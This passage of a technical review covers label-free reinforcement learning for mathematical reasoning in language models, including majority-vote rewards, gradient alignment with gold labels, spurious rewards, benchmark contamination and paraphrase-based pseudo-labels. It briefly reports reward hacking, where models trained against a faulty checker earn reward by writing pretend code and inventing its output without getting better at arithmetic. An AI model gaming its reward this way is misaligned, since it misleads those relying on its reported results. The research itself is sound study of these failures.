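On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small step along a question's own gradient changed the model's output on that question only 1.7 to 1.9 times as much as a step along another question's gradient. In batches of 64 or 128 questions, a question's own gradient accounted for 0.09% to 0.83% of the change in the model's output on that question, depending on the model and the batch size.

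The figure of less than 1% makes the share look slightly smaller than it is. In the published measurements, a step ten times as large produced roughly a hundred times as much change, so the measure is squared. Taking the square root gives about 3% to 9%, which is still small. The share also depends heavily on batch size. With 16 questions per step, as Shafayat and colleagues used, it was 3.4% for Qwen3-1.7B-Base and 25.7% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, even on the squared measure.

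In the first batch of 256 questions, 76 had a wrong majority and at least one correct sample. To a first approximation, the update from the vote still raised the expected gold reward on 82% of them. The researchers measured how well the update matched each question's own gold gradient by taking the cosine between them, which is 1 if the two point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposed. Most of this alignment came from the other questions in the batch, which contributed 0.075 to the cosine on average, almost exactly what they contributed under gold labels. The question's own wrong vote contributed 0.007.

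It is surprising that the last number is positive, because the advantages alone are negatively correlated on such a question. Responses with different answers must share a feature that earns more reward under both the vote and the gold label. That feature could well be a readable final answer, since only 67% of the untrained model's responses had one, and both rewards were 0 for the rest.

### Shrinkage and misdirection

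Wilson and colleagues split the update from the vote into a part along the gold update and a part at right angles to it:

$$G_{\text{vote}} = (1-\kappa)\,G_{\text{gold}} + E_\perp$$

The number $\kappa$ is the shrinkage, the fraction of the gold update that the vote fails to deliver. (The paper writes it as $\beta$, which here stands for the penalty on drifting from the reference model.) The vector $E_\perp$ is the misdirection. Its relative size is $R = \|E_\perp\| / \|G_{\text{gold}}\|$, and the cosine between the two updates is

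$$\cos(G_{\text{vote}}, G_{\text{gold}}) = \frac{1-\kappa}{\sqrt{(1-\kappa)^2 + R^2}}$$

Shrinkage acts much like a lower learning rate, and only misdirection changes the direction in which the model moves. At the start of training, shrinkage was −0.055, so training on the voted labels moved the model slightly further along the gold direction than training on the gold labels did. Misdirection was 0.43, and the cosine between the two directions was 0.93, an angle of about 22 degrees.

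Those figures leave out the questions on which all samples earned the same gold reward, because gold labels produce no update there. The reported counts imply that the first batch had 92 such questions and that no sample answered any of them correctly. The vote still produced updates for them. Including them raised misdirection to 0.75, but it also raised the component along the gold direction from about 1.06 to about 1.44 times the length of the gold update. Questions without a single correct sample thus pushed the model partly in the direction of the gold update. This again suggests that some of what the two rewards share early in training is a preference for complete, readable responses rather than correct ones.

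### When errors cancel

Misdirection depends on how the errors from different questions add up. A hundred errors of equal size that all point the same way produce a sum 100 times as long as one of them. If their directions are unrelated, the sum is only about 10 times as long. The second proposition in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* applies this to a batch of $B$ questions, of which a fraction $\varepsilon$ have a wrong majority:

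$$R^2 = \varepsilon\,\frac{s_e^2}{s_g^2}\cdot\frac{1+(\varepsilon B-1)\,\rho_e}{1+(B-1)\,\rho_g}$$

The errors have typical length $s_e$, and the gold gradients have typical length $s_g$. The error coherence $\rho_e$ measures how much the errors on different questions push the parameters in a common direction, and $\rho_g$ is the same measure for the gold gradients.

If the errors have nothing in common, $\rho_e$ is 0 and misdirection shrinks to zero as the batch grows, however many labels are wrong, but if they share a direction, it levels off at $\varepsilon\,(s_e/s_g)\sqrt{\rho_e/\rho_g}$. The table applies the formula to a case in which half the labels are wrong, errors are as long as gold gradients, and $\rho_g$ is 0.022.

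| Questions in the batch | Misdirection with unrelated errors | Misdirection with errors as coherent as gold gradients |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| 256 | 0.28 | 0.54 |
| 4,096 | 0.07 | 0.50 |

In Qwen3-4B-Base, the gold gradients of two questions had an average cosine of 0.022 when both questions had a correct majority, and 0.0066 when both had a wrong one. The errors of the vote had average cosines of 0.0004 and 0.0002 in the two groups, about the same as with a purely random reward. These cosines are all tiny, but a batch of 256 questions contains more than 32,000 pairs. The part that gold gradients share became larger than the part specific to each question at 37 to 66 questions, depending on the model.

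Wrong majorities seem to come mostly from mistakes specific to one problem, such as a misread condition in one and a dropped sign in another, while correct solutions to different problems have more in common.

The researchers checked this on five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Even two gold updates from different sets of questions agree imperfectly, with cosines from 0.37 to 0.84, so a direct comparison of vote and gold would look worse than it should. They therefore corrected for noise:

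$$c_\infty = \frac{X}{\sqrt{YZ}}$$

where $X$ is the cosine between a vote update on one half of the questions and a gold update on the other half, $Y$ is the cosine between gold updates on the two halves, and $Z$ the cosine between vote updates. The result estimates how well the two would agree on an unlimited batch. It came out between 0.997 and 1.013 for all five models. (Sampling error can take the estimate above 1.) For the two Llama models, the uncertainty was large enough to allow a true value of 0.92 to 0.94.

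### Random errors and shared errors

To separate the effects of the number of errors and their structure, Wilson and colleagues corrupted the gold rewards for the same Qwen3-1.7B-Base responses in two ways. One method flipped the rewards of randomly chosen responses. The other flipped the rewards of the longest correct and the shortest incorrect responses, which favours short responses on every question. They also compared several label-free rewards.

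| Reward | Wrong rewards | Error coherence | Corrected cosine with gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold, flipped at random | 20.4% | 0.0012 | 1.011 |
| Gold, flipped by length | 20.4% | 0.0428 | 0.287 |
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.0003 | 0.997 |
| Answer of one randomly chosen sample | 18.9% | 0.0063 | 0.961 |
| Self-certainty (Intuitor) | Not defined | 0.0485 | 0.902 |
| Trained reward model | Not defined | 0.0543 | 0.982 |

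When a fifth of the rewards were wrong, random flips left the update's direction intact, but flips that followed a shared rule nearly destroyed it. When the shared rule made 31% of the rewards wrong, the update pointed slightly away from gold, at −0.129.

If each reward $r$ flips at random with probability $\varepsilon$, its expected value becomes $(1-2\varepsilon)r + \varepsilon$. Subtracting the group average removes the constant $\varepsilon$, so the expected update is $1-2\varepsilon$ times the update from gold labels. With 20% flips, the expected update is 60% as long and points in the same direction.

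The last two rows suggest that error coherence alone doesn't decide the outcome. The reward model had the most coherent errors in the table and still came close to gold. Coherence measures whether errors agree with one another, but their size and their angle to the gold update matter too. The evidence supports only the weaker conclusion that errors without a common direction do little harm in a large batch, while errors with one may do a lot.

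*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) reports a compatible result from full training runs. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B to add and subtract decimals, and built faults into the program that checked the answers. Moderate random errors only slowed training. When the checker also accepted any response containing "Certainly", accuracy levelled off too low because the model soon earned full reward without getting better at arithmetic. When the word was "python", accuracy fell almost to zero because the model began writing pretend code and inventing its output.

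They also tried a checker that accepted answers close to the correct one. Accepting only those on one side of it halved the range of wrong answers that passed, so the checker made fewer errors at the start, but the final accuracy was worse. Presumably the model learned to always overestimate or always underestimate. These faults followed fixed rules that a model could learn to exploit, however, whereas a vote's errors change as the model changes.

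*Rate or Fate?* (2026) describes a noisy reward by $J$, the share of correct samples that earn a 1 minus the share of incorrect samples that do. As Egashira and colleagues summarise the theory, training with random errors can succeed if $J$ is positive and collapses if it is negative. Random flips of 20% give $J = 0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$, the same factor as above. On a question with a wrong majority, no correct sample earns a 1, so $J$ is always negative. In the eight-sample example it is $0 - 3/6 = -0.5$. The same vote can therefore have a negative $J$ on one question and a positive $J$ across the batch.

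### The cost of a model's own mistakes

In experiments, training a model on deliberately wrong labels often does modest harm but seldom none. Rahman and colleagues found that, with up to 30% of the labels wrong, results in most of their settings stayed close to those with clean labels. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, cites a loss of 1.5 points across five mathematics benchmarks when 10% of the labels were the model's own wrong answers, and 9.8 points when all of them were. Such labels also lowered the model's pass@k below its level before training for every $k$ above 1, so the model could no longer find some correct answers that it could find before.

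Yang and colleagues compared wrong labels that the model itself gives as answers with wrong labels that it practically never produces. The second kind give every sample a reward of 0, so they cause no update. The scores are averages over six mathematics benchmarks, and the untrained model scored 24.8%.

| Share of wrong labels | Labels the model never produces | The model's own wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
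| 10% | 44.5% | 38.2% |
| 50% | 36.1% | 35.5% |
| 90% | 36.2% | 21.7% |

A wrong majority is always one of the model's own answers, so the right-hand column is the relevant one. With half the labels wrong, the model still gained more than 10 points, but with 90% wrong it ended below its starting point. The 6-point gap with 10% wrong is larger than the other studies suggest and may partly reflect variation between runs.

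*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) is more pessimistic and stresses that real labelling errors are often systematic. According to Egashira and colleagues, replacing reference answers with random ones destroyed the benefit of training in its experiments, while replacing them with another language model's wrong answers only reduced it. This does not contradict the result on random flips, because flipping 20% of the rewards leaves most of the gold signal in place, whereas replacing the answer with a random number removes it.

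### How the two runs drift apart

Two runs can agree at each step and still end with different results. Wilson and colleagues tested both of their models on MATH-500 after 20 steps. Single-sample accuracy rose by 23.7 points with the vote and 26.2 with gold labels. The accuracy of the majority answer among 64 samples (maj@64) rose from 0.747 to 0.772 with the vote and to 0.845 with gold labels. Voting therefore achieved about 90% of the gold-label gain in single-sample accuracy but only a quarter of the gain in majority accuracy.

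Training did correct some wrong majority answers. Before training, the majority answer was wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500. After 20 steps it was right on 13 of these, or 20%, while repeated sampling from one model would change about 7%. Only 3 of the 68 correct majorities became wrong. The model had not trained on the benchmark, and only one of the 134 problems appeared word for word in the training collection, so the corrections came almost entirely from updates on other questions.

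A larger batch does not seem to close the gap with gold labels. When the batch was doubled to 512 questions, training on the vote was still about 4 points behind training on gold labels in maj@64 on the hardest problems at step 10, although the uncertainty range includes zero. The researchers therefore asked whether errors that cancel within a batch might build up over time.

They compared the errors at nine successive steps. The errors at two different steps had an average cosine of 0.030, compared with 0.001 for a random reward and 0.400 for the gold gradients. The sum of unrelated errors should grow roughly with the square root of the number of steps, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.540 in these data. The actual exponent was 0.594, so the errors accumulated slightly faster than a random walk would. The gold signal grew faster still, with an exponent of 0.762. If these rates persisted,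 the errors would shrink relative to the signal, so it is uncertain whether this accumulation explains the gap, and nine steps are too few to tell.

Voting again at every step keeps the update close to the gold direction, although it also lets an error reinforce itself. At step 20, the researchers relabelled the current model's responses with the untrained model's majority answers. These older labels were nearly as accurate as fresh votes (33% correct compared with 35%), but they delivered only 63% of the gold component, while fresh votes delivered 98%.

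These training results all come from Qwen3-4B-Base, with two runs per reward. The analysis covers about 20 steps. In the run with the vote, the variety in the model's outputs rose sharply after step 15, and the researchers did not investigate this rise. They also compared raw gradients, although their optimiser rescales each parameter's gradient before applying it.

### Repeated questions and shared misconceptions

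The effects of wrong labels can cancel out in the overall direction a batch moves the model, even while repeated votes lock in a wrong answer to a particular question. Both happened in the run on 32 questions with wrong majority answers, where the model settled on wrong answers to all of them but improved on other benchmarks.

The training conditions in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* help the errors from wrong labels cancel. Training ran for 20 steps of 256 questions and used 5,120 of the 29,000 problems in the collection, so the model presumably saw each question at most once. Test-time training instead repeats a small set of questions. Zuo and colleagues made 80 passes over the 30 problems of AIME 2024. When a question returns with the same wrong majority, its error points in much the same direction as before, so the errors add up instead of cancelling. A set of 30 problems is also smaller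 than the 37 to 66 questions at which the shared part of the gold signal starts to dominate. Lin and colleagues likewise made 30 passes over one benchmark in the run where they found that over half of the problems degraded.

Wilson and colleagues predict that cancellation will fail when the same questions return often, but they did not test this. Results from Yang and colleagues provide a partial test. With half the labels replaced by the model's own wrong answers, training on 4,000 problems instead of 800 raised the average score from 35.5% to 37.8%. But the score rose more, from 36.1% to 40.5%, when the wrong labels were answers the model never produces and therefore cannot reinforce. The improvement may simply come from having more useful problems.

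Wilson and colleagues also expect cancellation to fail when a misconception affects many questions, though they did not test this case either. Suppose a model treats dependent events as independent in every probability problem. Its wrong answers would differ from one problem to the next, but each vote would reinforce the same faulty step. Training on more such problems would strengthen the error instead of averaging it out. Mathematics benchmarks mix many topics, which may make shared errors rarer there than in tasks where a model applies one biased standard of judgement throughout.

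Errors that start out specific to individual questions may also become shared across questions during training. The model that gave 0 as its final answer to every question made the same mistake throughout, and Ding's theory attributes collapse on a large training set to the influence common to all questions. A large batch suppresses what is specific to each question and keeps what the questions share, whether that is sound reasoning or a habit of answering 0. Nobody has yet measured error coherence during a collapse, so it is not known whether coherence rises before accuracy falls.

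## How much of the reported gain is learning

A model that scores higher after label-free training may have become better at mathematics. But its score also rises if it learns to write answers in the form the scoring program expects, develops a stronger habit that happens to suit the benchmark, recalls questions from pretraining, or merely gives more consistent answers. The published gains are large enough for several of these causes to contribute.

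### The reported gains

The table gives pass@1, in percent, before and after Zuo and colleagues trained each of six models with TTRL on the benchmark's own questions. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 28.6 → 48.9 | 32.7 → 73.0 | 24.9 → 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
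| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.9 → 23.3 | 34.8 → 56.6 | 60.5 → 80.5 | 31.8 → 33.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved almost as much as it did in a run that used gold labels for the same test questions.

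Zuo and colleagues report two sets of results for TTRL, one for sampled answers and one for greedy answers, so summaries give different starting points for the same model. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-7B went from 12.9% to 40.2% on sampled answers and from 16.7% to 43.3% on greedy ones. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved only on sampled answers, where its accuracy doubled. Its greedy answers were right on 6 of the 30 problems both before and after training. Sharpening would produce this pattern, but the greedy starting scores come from another paper, which may have prompted the model differently.

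Shafayat and colleagues gave Self-Rewarded Training a harder test by measuring accuracy on competition problems outside the training set. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH, or on AIME problems from 1983 to 2023, the method at its peak matched training on gold labels to within statistical uncertainty. When they trained on DAPO, its peak accuracy was about 75% of the gold-label run's final accuracy, but its share of the gain was smaller because the untrained model already solved some of the problems. This peak was roughly double the base model's accuracy, so the gold-label run must have ended at about 2.7 times the base accuracy, which means the method delivered about 60% of the gold-label gain.

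### Passing the starting majority

Anyone with unlabelled test questions can take a majority vote of a model's answers without training it. On MATH-500, that alone would have raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 46.7% to 66.4%. TTRL's 37-point gain shrinks to 17 points when measured against this majority vote. Shafayat and colleagues compared majority votes before and after their own test-time training and found only limited gains.

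TTRL can exceed the accuracy of the starting model's majority vote because updates on some questions can correct the majority answer on others. Suppose the vote is right on six questions out of ten. If training moves the correct answer from second place to first on two of the other four, further training rewards the correct answer on those two as well, and accuracy can reach 80%. Zuo and colleagues attribute the gain beyond the starting majority to this process, in which a better model produces better labels for its own next update.

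However, large gains don't seem to require fresh votes. Shafayat and colleagues also trained a model on fixed labels, chosen by the untrained model's votes before training began. It did about as well as with fresh votes, and training was more stable. Fixed labels don't guarantee stability, though, since accuracy fell to zero in He and colleagues' fixed-vote run. If labels from the untrained model are enough, much of the improvement must come from something the model can learn even from those labels.

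### Learning to finish an answer

Some of the gain may come from the model picking up the habit of ending with a readable answer. Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B separately on each of MATH-500's five difficulty levels, and their results suggest how much this habit could matter.

| Level | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Average tokens before | Average tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
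| 1 (easiest) | 25.9% | 71.2% | 2,339 | 624 |
| 2 | 33.0% | 76.2% | 2,125 | 614 |
| 3 | 36.3% | 76.3% | 2,121 | 672 |
| 4 | 32.5% | 58.7% | 1,775 | 784 |
| 5 (hardest) | 22.3% | 39.2% | 1,751 | 985 |

The paper presents these figures as evidence that the model lacks the knowledge to improve on hard problems. More surprisingly, the untrained model scored barely higher on the easiest problems than on the hardest, and it wrote its longest responses to the easiest ones. If mathematics were the main obstacle, accuracy would have fallen steadily with difficulty, as it more or less did after training. More likely, many responses hit the 3,072-token limit or never stated an answer that the program could extract. The untrained Qwen2.5-32B also scored lower on MATH-500 than the untrained Qwen2.5-7B, which is hard to explain by mathematical ability.

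In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B on MATH with certainty-based rewards. They then separated the two skills by sorting the model's responses to MATH-500 by whether the answer was correct and whether the format was correct.

| Training steps | Right answer, right format | Right answer, wrong format | Wrong answer, right format | Wrong answer, wrong format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
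| 0 | 260 | 31 | 169 | 36 |
| 20 | 288 | 1 | 204 | 2 |
| 40 | 261 | 0 | 233 | 2 |

In the first 20 steps, the number of correct answers in the right format rose by 28. The number of correct answers in any format went from 291 to 289, so the model had improved only at formatting. By step 40 it had become worse at mathematics. Zhang and colleagues report 235 correct answers at that point, but their categories of correct answers add up to 261. They appear to have swapped the totals for correct and incorrect answers, which makes the decline look almost twice as large as it was.

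Zhang and colleagues also found that certainty-based rewards gave little improvement to instruct models, which are already trained to follow instructions. To investigate, they mixed the parameters of a base model and its instruct version in different proportions and trained each mixture. Mixtures with up to 15% of the instruct model improved, while those with 20% or more hardly did. They attribute this to entropy, since the instruct model's outputs vary less from the start, leaving less room for sharpening. But an instruct model also formats its answers properly from the start, so the small gains could instead reflect a lack of formatting errors to correct, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

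The starting prompt can create similar room for improvement. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed that the official chat template, a fixed wrapper around the question, substantially lowers Qwen base models' scores on MATH-500. When they replicated earlier experiments, much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent gain only brought it back to its score without the template, using greedy decoding.

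Format cannot account for the whole gain. TTRL raised DeepSeek-R1-LLaMA-8B from 51.7% to 69.2% on AIME 2024, and that model had already been trained extensively in long reasoning, so it should rarely fail to state an answer. TTRL on one benchmark also raised scores on the others, which Zuo and colleagues offer as evidence of general improvement. Format could also explain that result, because a habit of finishing answers would carry over to new questions just as a better method would.

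### Gains from random and wrong rewards

Unlike *No Free Lunch*, *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested majority voting. It also tested a reward for format alone and others that were even worse. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 300 steps on a separate set of mathematics problems, changing only the reward between runs. Before this training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500.

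| Reward | What earns a 1 | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Gold label | The correct answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | The untrained model's majority answer among 64 samples | 27.1 |
| Wrong majority | The same, using only questions where that answer is wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Format | Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

The format reward achieved about half the gain of the majority vote. Training only on questions where the majority answer was wrong scored just 3 points lower than training on all the votes. On this model and this benchmark, a gain of 27 points is therefore very weak evidence that the votes were right.

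Shao and colleagues suggest two reasons why wrong labels might help. Many are close to the correct answer, so they reward mostly sound reasoning, and a response can match any label only if it ends in a readable answer. Neither reason applies to random rewards, so they examined the model's responses before training. They found that 65% contained Python code, although the model had no way to run it and made up the output. Responses with code were right 60.9% of the time, and those without it 28.0%. During training, the use of code rose to around 90% or higher with the format, wrong-majority and random rewards. With majority-vote rewards, it was 72% after 150 steps. Making the original model begin its responses with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy to 64.4% without any further training.

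Shao and colleagues' breakdown shows that code reasoning explains only part of the gain. After 150 steps of training on majority votes, the model solved 135 more of the 500 problems than before. About 68 of these came from problems on which it had switched from words to code. Another 29 came from 56 problems that it answered in words both times, where accuracy rose from 37.5% to 89.3%. The researchers call code reasoning a case study and mention less repetition as another habit that training can strengthen.

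Random rewards can strengthen a model's habits even though they should push each response up as often as down. Shao and colleagues left the exact mechanism open in the first version of their paper, but in the February 2026 revision they attribute the effect to clipping in GRPO. With a clipping range of 0.2, a push stops having an effect once a token's probability has moved by more than 20% in the direction of the push. A token with a probability of 0.9 cannot rise by 20%, because its probability would exceed 1, so upward pushes on it always have an effect. Downward pushes stop having an effect once its probability falls below 0.72. A token with a probability of 0.02 can reach both limits. Likely tokens therefore tend to become likelier, which strengthens the model's existing habits.

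When Shao and colleagues switched clipping off, random rewards no longer produced the same rise within 650 steps, although some runs with other random seeds improved or got worse by chance. The explanation remains disputed. *Checking the Checkers* cites a study that found the clipping bias too small to provide a signal and also found gains from random rewards on models outside the Qwen family. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipped updates under random rewards mainly change the entropy of the outputs. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), researchers trained a version of OLMo-2 with random rewards on strings of random tokens. The results depended sharply on whether the string followed an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The researchers saw the same pattern in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and concluded that a prompt can bring out useful behaviour, which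 some of the random updates then reinforce.

Results conflict on whether label-free training helps models outside the Qwen family. Shao and colleagues ran TTRL on ten models and found strong gains on Qwen models but often none on Llama and OLMo. Zuo and colleagues report gains on MATH-500 from 43.9% to 61.6% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and from 40.8% to 51.0% for Mistral-Nemo-Instruct. Lin and colleagues also started Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct at 43.9% but reached only 52.1%. Even before training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scores 36.8% in *Spurious Rewards* and 48.6% in the TTRL paper. Because prompting or scoring differs this much, the evidence doesn't support the claim that voting works only on Qwen, but the size of the gain on other models is very uncertain.

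### Questions seen in pretraining

Wu and colleagues propose a simpler explanation, that Qwen responds to almost any reward because it has already seen the benchmark questions. To test this, they gave models the first 60% of each question and counted how often the models completed the rest word for word.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
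| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also correctly answered 53.6% of these incomplete MATH-500 questions. TTRL's headline results come from the first three benchmarks, while the last two contain questions that appeared after the Qwen2.5 models.

Contamination is a particular problem for label-free training because it also affects the labels. If a model has memorized an answer, its samples will tend to agree on it, and the vote will be right more often than on a new question of the same difficulty. Label accuracy measured on these benchmarks may therefore overstate label accuracy on unfamiliar problems.

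The gains from TTRL are largest on MATH-500, smaller on AMC and smallest on AIME 2024. Qwen's completion rates follow the same order, but the difficulty of the benchmarks explains the order of the gains just as well as memorization does. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's gains also follow this order, although its base model could complete hardly any of the questions.

To rule out memorization, Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on newly generated arithmetic problems, which were long expressions with random numbers. Correct rewards gave steady gains. Random rewards made training unstable and did not reliably improve the model, and rewarding wrong answers quickly damaged it. They conclude that contamination, rather than strong mathematical ability, explains the earlier gains.

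That conclusion goes further than the experiment. Novelty is not the only difference between evaluating a long expression and solving a competition problem, and a habit that helps with one may not help with the other. Wu and colleagues also do not include ordinary majority voting, which produces a mixture of right and wrong labels, in their list of spurious rewards. *Exploration vs Exploitation* objects that its own training data do not appear among the listed sources for Qwen2.5-Math. But Wu and colleagues audited the test questions, which a model could recall even if its training data in that paper were clean.

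Recent competition problems allow a closer comparison, but the evidence from them is mixed. Shao and colleagues found that on AIME 2024, random and wrong rewards each raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for gold labels. On AIME 2025, gold labels did clearly better than all the other rewards, including majority voting, which changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Shafayat and colleagues, however, found that when the same model trained on MATH, it gained about as much on AIME 2025 from voting as from gold labels. The first result suggests that much of the gain on older benchmarks depends on familiarity, and the second suggests that voting works about as well as gold labels on new problems, but each rests on 30 questions.

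### Sharpening under gold labels

Even when a model really does improve on new questions, it may only be giving answers it already knew more reliably. According to Zhang and colleagues, Yue and colleagues (2025) found that reinforcement learning with gold labels raised pass@1 in mathematics and code but not pass@k at large k, as *DeepSeekMath* had reported earlier. Unlike the other explanations, this one also applies to the gold-label runs. A label-free method that matches gold-label training may therefore match it only in making known answers more reliable.

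If a model solves a problem in 5% of its attempts, its pass@1 is 5% and its pass@64, the chance that at least one of 64 samples is correct, is about 96%. If training raises its success rate to 60%, pass@1 rises by 55 points and pass@64 by fewer than 4. If training instead makes the model always give a wrong answer, pass@1 falls by only 5 points, but pass@64 falls from 96% to zero. Pass@k is therefore better for detecting this kind of loss. It is less useful when guessing is easy. On four-option questions, for example, 16 random guesses include the right answer 99% of the time.

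Whether sharpening counts as learning depends on the purpose. It helps someone who needs one reliable answer per question, but not with the more ambitious aim of label-free training, which is to reach answers that people cannot supply and that the model does not already find. The corrected majorities in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* show that training can do more than reinforce the answer that first won each vote, but a correct answer that moves from second place to first is one the model could already produce.

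### Controls that separate the explanations

The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing several model families and including runs with spurious rewards as controls. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu add a control that needs less compute. Training that is said to improve reasoning should at least beat few-shot prompting, where the untrained model is given a few worked examples in the prompt. Together with the other experiments, these recommendations give the following set of controls.

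| Control | What it can rule out |
|---|---|
| Few-shot prompting of the untrained model | A poor starting prompt |
| A reward for format alone | Gains from readable answers |
| Random rewards on the same questions | Habits that almost any training would strengthen |
| Models from other families | Habits or memories peculiar to one family |
| Questions newer than the model | Recall of the benchmark |
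| Maj@k and pass@k, before and after | Mere sharpening |

A run with gold labels under the same settings belongs beside all of these, since it shows how much there was to gain.

Training with several seeds also matters, especially when the benchmark is small. If a model's true accuracy on AIME-style problems is 40%, the random selection of 30 problems for a test shifts its score by about 9 points in either direction. Repeating the training with new seeds doesn't remove that uncertainty, but it shows how much more the training adds.

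Choosing when to stop training can also bring gold labels into a comparison. Shafayat and colleagues compare peaks, and finding a peak requires scoring the test questions. Their held-out 1% of DAPO solves this problem but still requires some labels. Zuo and colleagues set the number of passes by the size of each benchmark, but they also describe failed runs on AIME 2024 with an unsuitable temperature or batch size. A researcher who finds good settings by watching test accuracy has used the test labels, even if the reward never does. Zuo and colleagues propose choosing checkpoints by three label-free measures, which are entropy, the vote's reward and the share of the leading answer, but all three would also look excellent while a model locks in wrong answers.

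### Model sizes and subjects

The largest model in these experiments is Qwen2.5-32B. Zuo and colleagues say that TTRL "naturally scales" because majority votes are more accurate with bigger models. Their results support this between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. But Qwen2.5-32B finished less than 1 point above Qwen2.5-7B on AIME 2024 and less than 3 points above it on AMC and MATH-500, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B beat the 32B model by wide margins on AIME and AMC. Mathematical pretraining seems to matter more than size within this range. Shafayat and colleagues repeated their experiments with Qwen3-14B-Base and got much the same results as with their 7-billion-parameter model. Training was stable on MATH, gave mixed results on old AIME problems and collapsed on DAPO.

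The gains are smaller outside mathematics. Averaged over the six models in the first table, TTRL added 24 points on MATH-500, 20 on AMC and 15 on AIME 2024, but only 2.4 on GPQA, where Qwen2.5-Math-7B got slightly worse. The two mathematics models started close to the 25% expected from guessing, so their votes carried little information about the correct answers. Qwen3-8B started at 48.1% and gained 4.9 points, the most of the six. Gains were also limited in the science runs of Rahman and colleagues, where only the model with extra mathematical pretraining kept them.

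## Getting a better label from the model's own samples

When a model's most probable answer to a question is wrong, drawing more samples only makes the majority vote more likely to select it. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 therefore still train without labels but use information that a count of final answers leaves out, such as whether the answer stays the same when the question is reworded or how confident the model was while producing it. Without gold labels, each method depends on an assumption about how correct and incorrect answers differ.

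### Agreement across two wordings

In *Self-Harmony*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) start from the idea that a correct answer depends on what a question means, while many mistakes depend on how it is worded. When they gave several models both a question and a paraphrase of it, the models repeated correct answers more consistently than incorrect ones.

Their method draws samples for both versions. If $p_0(a)$ is the vote share of answer $a$ under the original wording and $p_1(a)$ its share under the new one, the pseudo-label is the answer with the highest harmonic mean:

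$$H(a) = \frac{2\,p_0(a)\,p_1(a)}{p_0(a)+p_1(a)}$$

The harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of two numbers, so an answer needs support under both wordings to score well. The following example uses 16 samples for each wording.

| Answer | Original wording | New wording | Total | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 (wrong) | 10 | 2 | 12 | 0.21 |
| 36 (correct) | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0.31 |
| 12 (wrong) | 0 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
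| 7 (wrong) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A vote on the original wording picks 42, a vote on the new wording picks 12, and a vote on all 32 samples picks 42. Only the harmonic mean picks 36.

Now suppose both wordings lead to the same mistake. The answer 42 gets eight samples and then seven, while 36 again gets five each time. The harmonic mean is 0.47 for 42 and 0.31 for 36, so the method chooses the wrong answer. The correct answer was perfectly stable, but the method also needs the wrong one to be unstable.

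How far the leading answer's share must fall under the new wording before it loses depends on the size of its lead. If 36 has a share of 0.30 under both wordings and 42 has 0.40 under the original, 42 loses only if its share under the new wording falls below 0.24. With all the votes pooled, it would lose only below 0.20. In a close contest, most of the benefit comes from adding the second wording, and the harmonic mean adds little. The harmonic mean matters more when a mistake dominates under one wording and nearly vanishes under the other.

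Wang, Huang and colleagues derive the rule from an objective that rewards an answer for being frequent and penalises it for depending on the wording:

$$J_\lambda(a) = I(Z_a; A) - \lambda\, I(Z_a; X)$$

Here $A$ is a sample's answer, $Z_a$ indicates whether that answer is $a$, $X$ is the wording, and $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. They conclude that $\lambda = 2$ gives the harmonic mean and $\lambda = 0$ the pooled vote.

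The proof has a gap. At one step it replaces the entropy of an answer's average share with the share itself, because the two rise together, but it leaves the penalty unchanged. This can change which answer is selected. For example, if one answer has shares of 0.30 and 0.05 and another has 0.10 both times, the harmonic mean ranks the second higher, but the objective ranks the first higher. The rule may still be good, but the evidence for it has to come from experiments.

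In practice, a single model is prompted to rewrite the problem, for instance as a story or by working backwards from the result, and then to solve its own version in the same response. The original question is still in the prompt when the model solves the rewritten one, so the second set of answers is less independent than answers to a separate question would be.

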